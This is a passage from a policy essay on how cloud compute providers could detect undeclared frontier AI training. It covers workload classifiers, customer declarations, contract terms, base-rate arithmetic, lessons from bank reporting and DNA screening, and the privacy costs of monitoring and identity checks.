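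Suppose a customer asks for 4,000 H100s for 90 days and declares that it will only run inference. In that time, the chips could complete a training run of slightly more than 10^25 operations. If the rack meters and network logs then show the regular cycle of training steps, the provider has a reason to ask the customer for an explanation. Heim and colleagues compare this to a bank asking a client to explain a suspicious transaction.

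Asking customers to declare their purposes can make a sign of training much more informative, even if the classifier doesn't improve. Suppose half of all harmless customers train models, and a concerning customer tries to hide its training and succeeds 40 percent of the time. Without declarations, the provider sees signs of training in 60 percent of concerning customers and about 50 percent of harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. Now consider only customers who declared inference. The classifier should detect training in the harmless ones only by mistake, say 3 percent of the time, roughly the false-alarm rate in the main telemetry experiment. The ratio rises to 60 ÷ 3 = 20. If 1 percent of these customers are concerning, a sign of training raises the probability that a customer is concerning to about 17 percent, compared with 1.2 percent without the declaration.

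A concerning customer can avoid this test by declaring that it will train a model. But the provider then knows to count the operations and ask for proof that the customer notified the regulator, which is much of what a regulator would want from the scheme.

False statements about the type of work are therefore risky for the customer, at least if it can't disguise the signals. False statements about scale are risky too, because the provider can compare them with the bill. The provider can only partly check a claim to be training several small models instead of one large one. It can check whether the groups of machines exchange data, but it can't easily tell whether one job continues from another's weights.

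Providers have no comparable way to check intent. A company that wants to design a toxin can say it is designing a vaccine and still tell the truth about everything the provider can measure. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will one day let customers prove facts such as which safety tests they ran, but even then the provider would have to take their word about the purpose.

### Vague answers, changed plans and secrecy

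Almost every customer could truthfully give "machine learning research" as its purpose, so no measurement could contradict that answer. The provider would do better to ask about things it can observe: whether the customer will train or run models, how many chips its largest job will use, when that job will start and end, and whether other companies will use the machines.

Honest customers also change their plans. A start-up may rent machines to run an existing model, find that the model isn't good enough, and start fine-tuning it. Egan and Heim would have providers watch for such departures from the stated purpose, and for orders that grow too large for the project the customer described. But suppose that, in the earlier example, 10 percent of the harmless customers who declared inference later start training and forget to say so. The provider would then see signs of training in nearly 13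 percent of harmless customers instead of 3 percent, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 20 to less than 5. Making declarations quick and free to amend would reverse much of that fall, especially if the provider is more lenient with customers who amend before they change their work than with those who amend only after being questioned.

Resellers often can't state their customers' purposes. A company that rents 5,000 GPUs and sells them by the hour doesn't know what will run on them next month, and it may know no more about its users' purposes than the provider does. It could at least declare that it is a reseller, so that the provider wouldn't treat a mixture of workloads as evidence of a false declaration. The reseller could then collect declarations from its larger customers and check them, since it knows which machines each one uses.

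Some honest customers will refuse to answer. Details of a future model are valuable, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI and rent out computing, so a customer may be handing its plans to a competitor. If refusals raise the share of harmless customers who fail the credential check from 10 to 30 percent, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.3, and a failure is then almost no evidence against a customer. Customers could instead give the details to a regulator, which would tell the provider only that it had received them.

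### What current terms allow

Standard cloud contracts already contain some of what a declaration scheme would need. To open an AWS account, a customer needs a valid email address and a way to pay, and the agreement doesn't require them to state a purpose. But AWS's service terms, updated in May 2026, let the company request information related to a customer's content to verify that the customer is complying with the agreement. Customers also promise that what they tell AWS is accurate, complete and not misleading, including when they request higher usage limits.

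That last clause could be useful because a customer that wants many GPUs will often have to request a higher limit. AWS could add a few questions about the workload to the request, and a false answer would breach the existing terms. Under the acceptable use policy it has had since 2021, AWS can also consider what a customer does to prevent violations when deciding whether the customer has broken the policy. A reseller that checks its own users would presumably benefit from this.

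CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* go further on inspection, reserving the company's right to access and read any information it reasonably believes necessary to enforce its terms. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits customers from concealing their identity and requires written permission to mine cryptocurrency or do security or malware research, so a security firm already has to declare its purpose. CoreWeave may investigate suspected violations but is not obliged to.

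Google's terms are broadly similar. Google Cloud (2026) holds customers responsible for the information they provide when they create an account, and its acceptable use policy forbids them to let third parties or end users misuse the service. In July 2026, Google Cloud clarified the handling of abuse by customers who come through its partners and haven't accepted Google's terms of service.

The largest customers negotiate their own contracts, and two of these are public because CoreWeave filed them with the US securities regulator. The *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers bare-metal servers. It restricts CoreWeave much more than the *Master Services Agreement* with Meta from the same year.

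| Contract | What the provider may look at | When it may suspend service | If the customer breaks the use policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, standard | Customer content only to run the service or obey the law | Security risk, possible fraud or liability, serious breach, unpaid bills, insolvency | AWS may remove content, suspend or terminate |
| CoreWeave, standard | Any information reasonably needed to enforce the terms | Any violation, even an unintentional one; unpaid bills | CoreWeave may suspend or terminate |
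| CoreWeave with Meta | Customer data only to provide the service or obey the law | Emergency maintenance, network security, a government or court demand | The violation counts as a breach of contract |
| CoreWeave with OpenAI | Customer data only when the law requires it | Legal orders, agreed outages, events outside its control, unpaid bills | OpenAI covers the cost of resulting claims; CoreWeave may not terminate |

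In its contract with CoreWeave, OpenAI promises that it has identified itself accurately and is not under sanctions. But CoreWeave agreed not to compile statistics about the service except those related to its own performance, such as uptime, error rates and capacity utilisation. CoreWeave could probably still count operations, but running a classifier to find out whether OpenAI was training or serving a model would be harder to justify under that clause. The contract's existence was also originally confidential.

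The provider's contractual rights are therefore weaker against OpenAI, one of the few customers that might train a frontier model, than against customers on standard terms. This makes commercial sense because OpenAI would not want to depend on machines that a supplier could switch off over a disputed use policy. But it means that voluntary questions are unlikely to reach the customers Egan and Heim had in mind. A legal duty could reach them, because even under the OpenAI contract, CoreWeave may look at customer data when the law requires it and may suspend service if a regulator with authority over it makes a binding demand.

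### What a lie costs

Whether a customer lies depends on how likely the provider is to notice and on the consequences if it does. Under its standard terms, AWS can suspend an account immediately for a serious breach and still charge the fees that accrue during the suspension. It can also end any customer's contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

Under its standard terms, if CoreWeave cancels a discounted reservation because of a serious violation, it reprices the time already used at its current on-demand rates and subtracts that from the customer's refund. Google may have added a financial penalty too. *Change record* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, describes a September change that lets Google charge a full month's fees for dishonesty or attempts to get around usage limits.

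These penalties matter more to a large customer than to a small one. At $2 per GPU-hour, a 90-day run on 38,000 H100s costs about $164 million, and losing the machines halfway through would delay the model by months. A fraudster with one server can open an account with another provider the same day. Losing future access is a serious threat only if other providers hear about the lie or the customer has few alternatives.

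Lying to a provider can also have legal consequences. It may be breach of contract or fraud, and American export law prohibits misleading the government indirectly through another person, which could cover a false answer that the provider passes on. This may not deter a criminal who is already planning worse offences. But if a customer promised to run inference and trained a model instead, the provider can prove the declaration was false without having to show that the customer intended to build a weapon.

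### Experience from other fields

The United States requires a licence to buy dangerous radioactive materials. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has tested the licensing system undercover three times.

In the first test, published in 2007, investigators set up two fake companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed one of them within 28 days without visiting it. The investigators altered the licence to remove its limit on quantity and got suppliers to agree to sell them 45 gauges containing radioactive material. The other company applied to a state, but the investigators withdrew that application after state officials said they would inspect the site.

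By the second test, published in 2016, inspections were standard. Regulators refused licences to two of the three fake companies, but an official accepted the third company's assurances about the safety measures it would put in place and issued the licence. The investigators used it to get one supplier's agreement to a sale, then altered the licence and used it to get a second supplier's agreement. Together, the two orders were large enough to put the material in a more dangerous category. A customer might split a training run in a similar way.

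For *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), GAO investigators forged licences instead of applying for them. They used the forgeries to buy radioactive material from two vendors, then refused the deliveries. The rules required vendors to confirm licences with the regulator only for larger quantities.

Three small tests can't show how often such deception succeeds, but in each successful attempt, someone relied on a document or a promise that they could have checked. A compute provider that accepts a scanned letter from a university takes the same risk as those vendors. Calling the university would give the credential a much higher likelihood ratio, because forgers would fail the check and nearly all honest customers would pass.

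Companies that make DNA to order also ask customers about purpose, but they have to read the sequence to make it, so they can also compare it with those of dangerous viruses and toxins. Under US government guidance from 2023, a match or another warning sign should lead to further questions about the customer and the intended use. The company can ask the customer's biosafety officer or laboratory director. Few AI companies have someone in an equivalent role whom a compute provider could call.

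Even this works only if the first check flags a problem. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), Edison, Toner and Esvelt ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval, and 36 shipped the order. A compute provider has to decide when to ask more questions from usage signals alone, which reveal far less about a customer's purpose than a DNA sequence does.

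AI companies began to use credentials for security work in 2026. Their models refuse many requests that could help an attacker, and these refusals also hinder people who defend networks. In February, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals can get fewer refusals by verifying their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of their teams. In April, OpenAI extended the programme and offered some verified users a more permissive model. Anthropic opened a Cyber Verification Program the same month for work such as searching for vulnerabilities and carrying out authorised attacks on a client's systems.

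These programmes reward customers for disclosure. Compute providers could do the same by offering verified customers larger quotas or faster approval, which would give honest customers a reason to produce a credential. In the earlier example, if the share of harmless customers who fail the check fell from 10 to 4 percent and the share of concerning customers who fail stayed the same, the likelihood ratio for a failure would rise from 4 to 10. A customer who failed would then have a 9 percent chance of being concerning.

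There seem to be no published figures on how many verified users later misused their access. OpenAI can look for misuse because it normally handles the prompts, and it warned in April that it might limit the permissive models where it can see less about who is using them and why. A company that only rents out servers has this limited visibility into all its customers.

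## False alarms, missed cases and rare events

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9 percent of training runs and had a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that were really training, was 97.4 percent. But most runs in the experiment were training. Training is presumably rare among customers who say they don't train models, and precision falls steeply when real cases are rare.

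### The same classifier on two groups of customers

Take a provider with 100,000 customers who say they don't train models, 20 of whom secretly do. Of these customers, 200 rent enough chips for a large training run, and they include 2 of the 20 real cases. Assume for now that the provider tests each customer once and that the two published rates apply to customers:

| | All customers | Large customers only |
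|---|---|---|
| Customers tested | 100,000 | 200 |
| Real cases among them | 20 | 2 |
| Real cases flagged (98.9 percent) | about 20 | about 2 |
| Honest customers flagged (3.06 percent) | about 3,060 | about 6 |
| Precision | 0.6 percent | 25 percent |
| Real cases left untested | 0 | 18 |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, but the base rate is 1 in 5,000 among all customers and 1 in 100 among the large ones. A provider that tested everyone would have to investigate about 155 honest customers for every real case it found.

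Filtering by size avoids more than 3,000 false alarms but misses 18 of the 20 real cases. Those misses are a serious problem for detecting fraud and other misuse that needs only one server, though they hardly matter for detecting frontier training.

A far more accurate classifier could make the filter less necessary. For half of all flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate among all customers would have to fall to about 1 in 5,000, roughly 150 times lower than the published rate. Among the large customers, a rate of 1 in 100 would be enough.

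The table's figures for missed cases are also optimistic, because they assume that customers use disguises the classifier has mostly seen before. The detection rate was 59 percent for the hardest new disguise devised without inside knowledge. At that rate, the provider would have a 35 percent chance of catching both large real cases. A large customer that it didn't flag would have a 0.4 percent chance of being a real case, compared with about 0.01 percent at the headline detection rate.

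### From 30-second windows to whole customers

The published rates apply to 30-second windows, but a provider would watch a customer for much longer. An hour contains 120 windows, so an honest customer would be falsely flagged about 3.7 times an hour on average (120 × 0.0306), which is too often for a provider to act on a single flagged window. If the errors were independent, 98 percent of honest customers would be flagged at least once within the hour.

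It can combine them, and the obvious method is to multiply likelihood ratios. A flag is about 32 times as likely in a training window as in an honest one (0.989 ÷ 0.0306). Starting from odds of 1 to 4,999, the probability that a customer is a real case would rise quickly:

- after one flag: 0.6 percent
- after two flags in a row: 17 percent
- after three flags in a row: 87 percent

Multiplying error rates across windows is valid only if an error in one window doesn't make an error in the next more likely, so ninety seconds of readings may not solve the problem of rare cases. If 3.06 percent of honest customers run work that resembles training in every window, and the others never do, the average false-alarm rate is the same. But the provider would flag the same 3,060 honest customers all day, and precision would stay at 0.6 percent however long the provider watched.

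Rahman and Tajdari don't report how the errors were spread over runs, but two of their results suggest that the errors cluster in certain runs. First, accuracy stayed between 98.2 and 99.0 percent for windows from 15 seconds to two minutes long, though longer windows should have averaged out most random errors. Second, they divided the runs into five groups for testing and give a margin of 0.84 percentage points on the accuracy. If that margin is the standard deviation between groups, it is more than four times what independent errors would produce with about 5,300 windows in each group. It is about what would result if the classifier tended to get whole runs right or wrong, although five groups allow only a rough estimate.

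If the errors in any two windows have a correlation of *r*, a standard formula from survey statistics gives *n* windows about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 120 windows in an hour carry about as much information as two independent ones.

A safer method is to test customers instead of windows. For each customer, the provider calculates one number over a chosen period, such as the share of a day's windows that the classifier labelled as training, and compares it with the same number for customers it knows to be honest. If only one honest customer in 1,000 exceeds 60 percent on a given day, a threshold of 60 percent gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per customer per day, even if the windows within a day are strongly correlated.

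Kimpson and colleagues tried a similar rule in their power simulation. It counted the flagged windows in a day and raised two false alarms in 2,000 days of honest use. The provider has to fix the period in advance, because checking repeatedly and stopping at the first alarm makes a false alarm more likely. Kimpson and colleagues' running product of weights allows continuous checking, but its guarantee depends on the windows being independent.

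Readings from different days are also correlated, because a customer whose work resembles training on Monday probably does the same work on Tuesday. After a few days, the provider would usually learn more from another kind of evidence, such as traffic logs or the customer's explanation, than from more of the same readings. Two kinds of evidence may still be wrong for the same reason. For example, bulk inference with a regular cycle could look like training in both chip counter and power meter readings.

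### Why error rates change in use

A published false-alarm rate is an average over the jobs the researchers chose to run. Rahman and Tajdari left out inference for many users at once, data-processing pipelines and predictive analytics.

The mix of customers affects the false-alarm rate even if the classifier's accuracy on each type of work stays the same. Suppose the classifier flags half of the honest customers who run bulk inference and 1 percent of the rest. If 4 percent of honest customers run bulk inference, the overall false-alarm rate is about 3 percent, close to the published figure. At a provider where 30 percent do, it is nearly 16 percent. Precision among the 200 large customers would then be about 6 percent instead of 25 percent.

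New software could be a larger problem than new chips, since the classifier did well on chip models it hadn't seen. If a popular program for serving models changed how it groups requests, many customers' readings would change in the same week, causing a cluster of false alarms.

Customers also adapt. All the disguises in the experiment used PyTorch, a standard framework for AI programs, and the experiment did not test what an evader could do by writing GPU programs directly. An honest customer that has had a false alarm might also rearrange its work to avoid another, and then look as if it had something to hide.

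No compute provider seems to have published a field trial of workload classification. A useful one would measure:

- the false-alarm rate per customer and per month, for each type of work
- how often the same honest customers set off repeated alarms
- the detection rate for hired testers who rent machines through ordinary accounts and try to hide training
- the share of a random sample of unflagged customers who turn out to be training
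- how fast the error rates rise if nobody refits the classifier
- how long it takes to clear an honest customer

The testers are necessary because real cases are too rare to estimate a detection rate from. If the testers hid 60 jobs and the provider found them all, the true detection rate would very probably be at least 95 percent.

Low false-alarm rates take far more data to establish. By a common rule of thumb, a test that raises no false alarms among *n* honest customers could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 3 ÷ *n*, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 5,000 would take about 15,000 honest customers without one false alarm. Rahman and Tajdari had 537 runs that involved no training. A provider with 200 large customers could not show a rate much below 1.5 percent in one round of testing, but it could examine every flag by hand.

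### How sure to be before acting

What a provider should do about a flag depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the customer is a real case, C_FP the cost of acting against an honest customer (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of failing to act against a real case (a false negative). The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when:

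*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

which rearranges to:

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The costs differ for each action, so each needs its own threshold. These figures are invented:

| Action | Cost if the customer is honest | Harm prevented if the case is real | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | $500 | $100,000 | 0.5 percent |
| Report to an authority | $20,000 | $500,000 | 4 percent |
| Cut off service | $5 million | $1 million | 83 percent |

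Asking the customer a question prevents the least harm, because many wrongdoers will have an answer ready, but it costs only $500, so even a flag with 0.6 percent precision is just enough to justify it. A flag among the large customers, at 25 percent precision, would also justify a report. The provider should still ask first, because a good answer might bring the probability of wrongdoing below 4 percent. A single flag in either group is far from enough to justify a cut-off.

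The threshold for cutting off service depends on how much harm a missed case would do, which nobody knows, and on what else the provider could do. If a hidden training run could do $1 billion of harm and the only alternative were to do nothing, the threshold would be 0.5 percent, and the provider should cut off all eight flagged large customers, six of whom are honest. But if the provider can ask a question and wait a day for the answer, an immediate cut-off prevents only the harm that would happen during that day. For a training run that lasts 90 days, this is probably very little. For a cyberattack in progress, it could be most of the harm, which would justify a temporary block at a much lower probability.

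A provider may also count only its own costs. It loses revenue if it wrongly cuts off a customer, but it doesn't bear the customer's lost work or the losses of a wrongdoer's victims. If the law heavily penalises missed cases but doesn't penalise mistaken reports, the provider's cheapest policy is to report almost everything.

### What happened with bank reports

American banks have decades of experience with that problem. They generally have to file a suspicious-activity report with the government when they identify a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, counted 4.8 million of them in its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), up from 4.3 million in 2022.

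It is harder to say how many of these reports help. The usual figure, 4 percent, comes from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large banks. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. At the median bank among those that kept track, 4 percent of reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. If that share held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry. In June 2026 two chairmen from the House Financial Services Committee (2026) cited the same 4 percent alongside the count for 2025, but the figure is nine years old and comes from a lobby group that wants fewer reports.

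Follow-up inquiries also understate how much investigators use the reports, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. FinCEN counted almost 64 million searches of its data in fiscal 2025. It also reports that 11.7 percent of the criminal investigations the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened that year began with a filing under the bank-reporting law, usually a suspicious-activity report. Anthony (2026), a critic of the system at the Cato Institute, testified to Congress that 275 IRS investigations began with such filings. About 20,000 suspicious-activity reports from fiscal 2025, or 0.4 percent of the total, involved people under investigation across five FBI programmes. Other agencies use the reports too, and some reports become useful only years later.

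Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not anything looks suspicious. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4 percent of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. A rule that makes providers report every customer above a computing threshold would be closer to this system than to suspicious-activity reporting. There seems to be no official figure for the share of suspicious-activity reports that investigators use.

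Survey results from people who use the data are much more favourable. In fiscal 2025, 91 percent of respondents called it valuable for detecting and deterring crime. But FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness, and GAO found response rates of only 2 to 10 percent in its surveys from 2018 to 2022.

Banks have strong reasons to report too much. *Testimony of John Court* (Court, 2026), given to Congress on behalf of the Bank Policy Institute, says that penalties for accidental omissions lead to many low-value reports. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025. If an unnecessary report costs a bank $500 and a missed one risks a penalty of $1 million, the cost rule gives a reporting threshold of 0.05 percent. Court has an interest in lighter rules, but the incentive to over-report does not depend on his testimony.

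Court notes that banks have to report a transaction if they can't identify a lawful purpose for it. A compute provider under a similar rule would have to report every regular power cycle it couldn't explain, including those from bulk inference. Court also says that banks classify ordinary customers as "high risk" and then drop them, because keeping such customers usually isn't worth the compliance work and the risk of penalties.

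Regulators have begun to respond. In October 2025 FinCEN told banks that they don't have to document decisions not to file a report. Rules proposed in 2026 would concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Raising the dollar thresholds for reporting is more contentious. GAO reported that doubling them would have cut cash reports by 65 percent and suspicious-activity reports by 21 percent in 2018, but law enforcement agencies worried about losing intelligence. Filtering compute customers by size involves the same trade-off between fewer reports and lost information.

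As with identity checks, supporters can reply that there are few large compute customers. In the example, the provider flags eight of its 200 large customers. An official could read all eight files, speak to the provider about each, and tell it which reports were useful. Bank examiners, by contrast, aren't allowed to know how investigators use the reports, according to Court.

This is a good reply where the concern is frontier training. It fails if the law also requires reports on small customers, because one round of testing would then produce about 3,080 reports from this provider alone. The incentive to over-report also remains when the numbers are small. If the law penalized only omissions, the provider might report most of its 200 large customers to be safe.

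### Wrongful suspension and appeal

Suspending a customer by mistake can do serious damage before anyone discovers the error, and a start-up might not survive a month-long review. At $2 per GPU-hour, a customer with 4,000 H100s pays $192,000 a day, and it could lose much more than that if the machines serve its own users.

The provider can reduce this damage by choosing a narrower measure. It could refuse new orders, or slow the network between servers, which would hinder a large training run but let many inference services continue. If this cost an honest customer $50,000 instead of $5 million and prevented the same $1 million of harm, the threshold for acting would fall from 83 percent to about 5 percent, and a flag among the large customers would be enough to justify acting.

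To appeal, a customer needs to know what it is suspected of. Banks must keep suspicious-activity reports confidential, which has made it unclear how much they can tell the customers concerned. Five US agencies addressed this in September 2026 in the Federal Reserve's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* explains that banks may discuss the suspicious activity itself with customers, and that the statement doesn't change the law.

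Compute providers could make the same distinction. They could tell a customer that its racks' power use has risen and fallen once a second since Tuesday, although the customer declared only inference. They wouldn't have to reveal whether they had made a report. Nor would they have to disclose the classifier's exact threshold, which would help evaders. The provider should also preserve the customer's data and any partly trained model, and have someone who wasn't involved in the decision review it within a few days.

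If providers had to compensate customers for wrongful suspensions, they would have more reason to investigate before suspending a customer. They might also become too reluctant to act against real cases, unless the law protected providers that followed a set procedure. Each successful appeal also gives the provider a confirmed example of honest work that resembles training, which it can use to refit the classifier.

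## What monitoring and identity checks cost in privacy

A false alarm leads someone to look through an honest customer's records. But even customers the provider never flags lose some privacy as soon as their records exist.

Monitoring and identity checks affect three interests. Individuals want control over their personal data, such as passport scans, home addresses and the text they send to a chatbot. Firms want to protect trade secrets, such as the size of their next model. Both also want to keep the government from searching through their affairs without good reason. These interests can conflict. If providers pool records through a government agency instead of exchanging them directly, their customers' trade secrets are safer from competitors, but the government learns more.

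| What the provider collects | Personal data | Trade secrets | State surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and chip counts | Little, unless the customer is an individual | Scale and timing of a project | A picture of who is building what |
| Chip counters, once a second | An individual's working hours | Type of job, possibly the model's family | The same, in more detail |
| Network records | Addresses of the customer's own users | Model size, business partners | Who communicates with whom |
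| Very fast physical readings | Possibly clues to users' text | The model's design | A possible route to content |
| Identity documents and login records | Name, address, face, whereabouts | Little | A name to attach to all the other records |
| Ownership | Private investors' names and holdings | Who finances the firm | Investors' foreign ties |
| Declared purpose | An individual's research interests | Product plans | A list of who works on what |

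### Is telemetry private if it leaves out the content?

Rahman and Tajdari describe their nine chip counters as "content-agnostic" and "privacy-preserving". The counters are content-agnostic, since they contain no text, code or weights, but they are only partly privacy-preserving.

By a rough count, the counters on a GPU that serves many users can't hold more than a tiny part of the users' text. Nine readings a second, at 16 bits each, carry at most 144 bits a second. The GPU might process 10,000 tokens a second, and ordinary text compresses to roughly 3 bits per token at best, so the text amounts to about 30,000 bits a second. The argument is weaker for a nearly idle machine that answers one person at 50 tokens a second, because that text amounts to only about 150 bits a second. Even then, most of what the counters record is heat and electrical noise.

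Trade secrets take up much less space. The earlier attack called Energon identified a language model's family from power and temperature readings. A provider can learn more by combining its records. In the simplest kind of parallel training, an exchange of 800 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients suggests a model with about 400 billion parameters. If the provider also estimates that the whole run took 10^26 operations, it can work out the number of training tokens:

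10^26 ÷ (6 × (4 × 10^11)) ≈ 4.2 × 10^13

The provider now has rough estimates of the model's size and the amount of training data (42 trillion tokens) without having read anything. Developers often keep both figures secret, and some large providers compete with their own customers. More complicated ways of splitting the model would make these estimates less reliable.

Finer signals reveal more. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia (2021) found that a physical signal from outside a GPU could reveal the detailed design of the network running on it. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) reconstructed more than 90 percent of the tokens in short passages from complete records of how a mixture-of-experts model routed them. They started with the routing records, so they didn't show that an outsider could get them from a power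 cable. They recommend handling such records as carefully as the text itself.

One of the more promising ideas for detecting misuse, Lv and colleagues' detector for harmful prompts, relies on a summary of the same routing. The summary should reveal less than the full record, but a provider that collects the full record to calculate it holds something close to its customers' conversations.

Finer signals can also make detection more accurate. When small fine-tuning updates were scattered among ordinary inference, Gargiulo and Kulp's fast power probe caught 48 to 88 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent for the once-a-second counters. The comparison favors the probe, because the evader in the counter experiment had studied the classifier, but taking millions of readings a second very likely still helps.

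A monitor can discard some of the detail, as Gargiulo and Kulp did with little loss of accuracy. But they still kept tens of thousands of readings a second, and there seems to be no published test of how much such a recording still reveals about a model's design. To detect large training runs, a rack meter needs only two readings a second for dozens of GPUs. So detecting frontier training, where monitoring works best, requires the least intrusive instruments. A provider has the most reason to use intrusive instruments when looking for small, disguised jobs.

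### Cato's eight premises

Identity checks raise a broader question, which is whether the information is worth collecting at all. In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued against broad KYC duties for AI. It breaks the case for them down into eight premises:

1. People are generally free to trade and to decide what records to keep.
2. Some kinds of transaction carry a higher risk of crime.
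3. Other ways of reducing that risk are missing or inadequate.
4. Reducing it requires knowing more about customers.
5. Companies can tell precisely when someone makes a risky transaction.
6. They will collect nothing unnecessary, or at least won't misuse it.
7. Detection leads to enforcement.
8. Enforcement benefits the public.

Cato disputes all but the first. Its example is an AI lab that has to ask a business customer how many accounts will do security work and what that work is, then keep the customer's logs for at least 30 days. Because this example involves ordinary AI use, not every objection applies equally to chip rental.

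Cato objects that nobody can separate dangerous security work from routine testing, and that a nervous government would count both as risky transactions. This is a good objection for ordinary AI use. For large clusters, the best reply is that a chip count, such as 758 H100s, gives a clear threshold. That threshold may still be in the wrong place, especially if dangerous models need less computing each year.

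Cato would first try heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and better security practices. This objection applies to both settings. But penalties only deter people whom the authorities can identify, so they depend partly on the records Cato wants to avoid. Another option for large training runs is to put the main duty on developers, as California has done. Providers' records would then serve only as a check.

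Cato's evidence that more knowledge doesn't help comes from banking. By its count, bank reporting cost $59 billion in one year, or about $2,100 for each of 28 million reports. The 275 tax-agency investigations that Cato compares with this cost are only part of the benefit, and a scheme for large clusters would involve far fewer customers. Cato's history of the banking rules is more worrying, because it suggests that a compute scheme that starts small might grow. Congress ordered cuts in 1994, complained about the volume in 2001 and ordered another review in 2020, but the reports kept coming.

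Cato's objection to precise detection is probably its strongest for ordinary AI use. A tester working for a rural hospital and a ransomware gang can send the same prompt, and if the lab asks about their purposes, the gang will lie. Cato expects such checks to "filter for candor, more so than criminality". A compute provider can at least check customers' claims about the type of work, though not about their intent. Someone who needs a single open-weight model can also avoid the checks cheaply by moving to their own hardware, but someone who needs 38,000 H100s can't.

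Cato warns against unnecessary collection because a thief could use logs of security work to find many companies' weaknesses. Records of large clusters would cover fewer customers, but each file would be more valuable. A foreign intelligence agency would pay a lot for a list of every frontier training run with its location and dates. The only good response in both cases is to collect less data and protect it better.

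Cato also doubts that detection leads to enforcement, because foreign offenders can ignore an American subpoena. This objection is weak for clusters, since a compute provider can switch off the machines wherever the customer lives, but it is stronger for ordinary AI use, where a banned user can download an open-weight model. Cato also fears that underfunded agencies would pursue start-ups instead of difficult cases, which would protect the largest companies from competition. Exempting small customers partly addresses this concern, though a start-up that trains large models would still have to comply.

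Cato accepts identity checks when a lab gives a few partners early access to its most capable models. Renting out a frontier-scale cluster is similar, since there are few customers and each can handle the paperwork. Cato's case against KYC is much stronger for customers who rent a single server.

### What critics said about the 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal for checking the identity of foreign customers would also affect Americans, because providers would have to establish which customers were American to know which were foreign. The checks had no minimum size and covered even free trials. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association of mostly small and medium-sized companies, concluded that providers would have to verify every customer, even someone starting a blog. The Consumer Choice Center made a similar objection on behalf of domestic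 users.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, pointed out that foreigners can get American driving licences, so customers would need a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate to prove American status. Providers would probably keep copies to satisfy auditors. The group wanted the rule to make providers destroy these promptly after confirming a customer's status. It also objected to keeping foreign customers' details, including payment data and the time of every login, for two years after they closed or last used their accounts.

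The department estimated that one check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 per review. A bank's review is probably more thorough than most cloud accounts would need, but the gap between these estimates matters most when a rule covers every customer. At the banks' rates, a provider with 100,000 customers would pay $50 million to $450 million. Checking only its 200 largest customers would cost at most $900,000.

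Critics also doubted that the checks would work. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, and ten other groups wrote that malicious customers wouldn't give their real identities. They relied on a report from the president's telecommunications advisory committee, which found that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign abuse. But that committee consists of industry executives, and it said nobody had briefed it on rigorous studies of the options. It was also considering cyberattacks rather than large training runs, and cyberattacks need few machines.

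The Global Network Initiative wrote in *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) that large stores of personal data attract both hackers and government orders.

Several critics preferred the proposal's exemption for providers that run programmes to deter abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) asked the department to specify what such a programme must contain. The industry associations say providers use these programmes to look for suspicious behaviour. The exemption would therefore mean fewer passport scans but more monitoring of what customers do, so it would be odd for a privacy advocate to support it unconditionally.

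### European and American legal limits

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, not companies, so it usually doesn't cover readings from a corporation's GPU cluster. It does cover the names of the corporation's directors, owners and engineers, as well as readings tied to an individual researcher's account.

Anyone who handles personal data under the GDPR needs a lawful basis. A European bank can rely on a legal obligation, because European law requires it to check its clients. No such law covers compute providers, and an American rule doesn't count as a legal obligation under the GDPR. A provider would instead have to show that it needs the data for its contract with the customer, or that it has a legitimate interest that the customer's rights don't outweigh.

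Under the principle of purpose limitation, a provider that collected an individual's usage data to prevent overheating can't reuse it as evidence for a regulator unless the new purpose is compatible with the old one or a European or national law allows it. Putting "we may check for undeclared training" in the privacy notice would help with transparency but wouldn't supply a lawful basis. The GDPR also requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and delete it when they no longer need it, so the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the two-year retention rule would conflict with the regulation.

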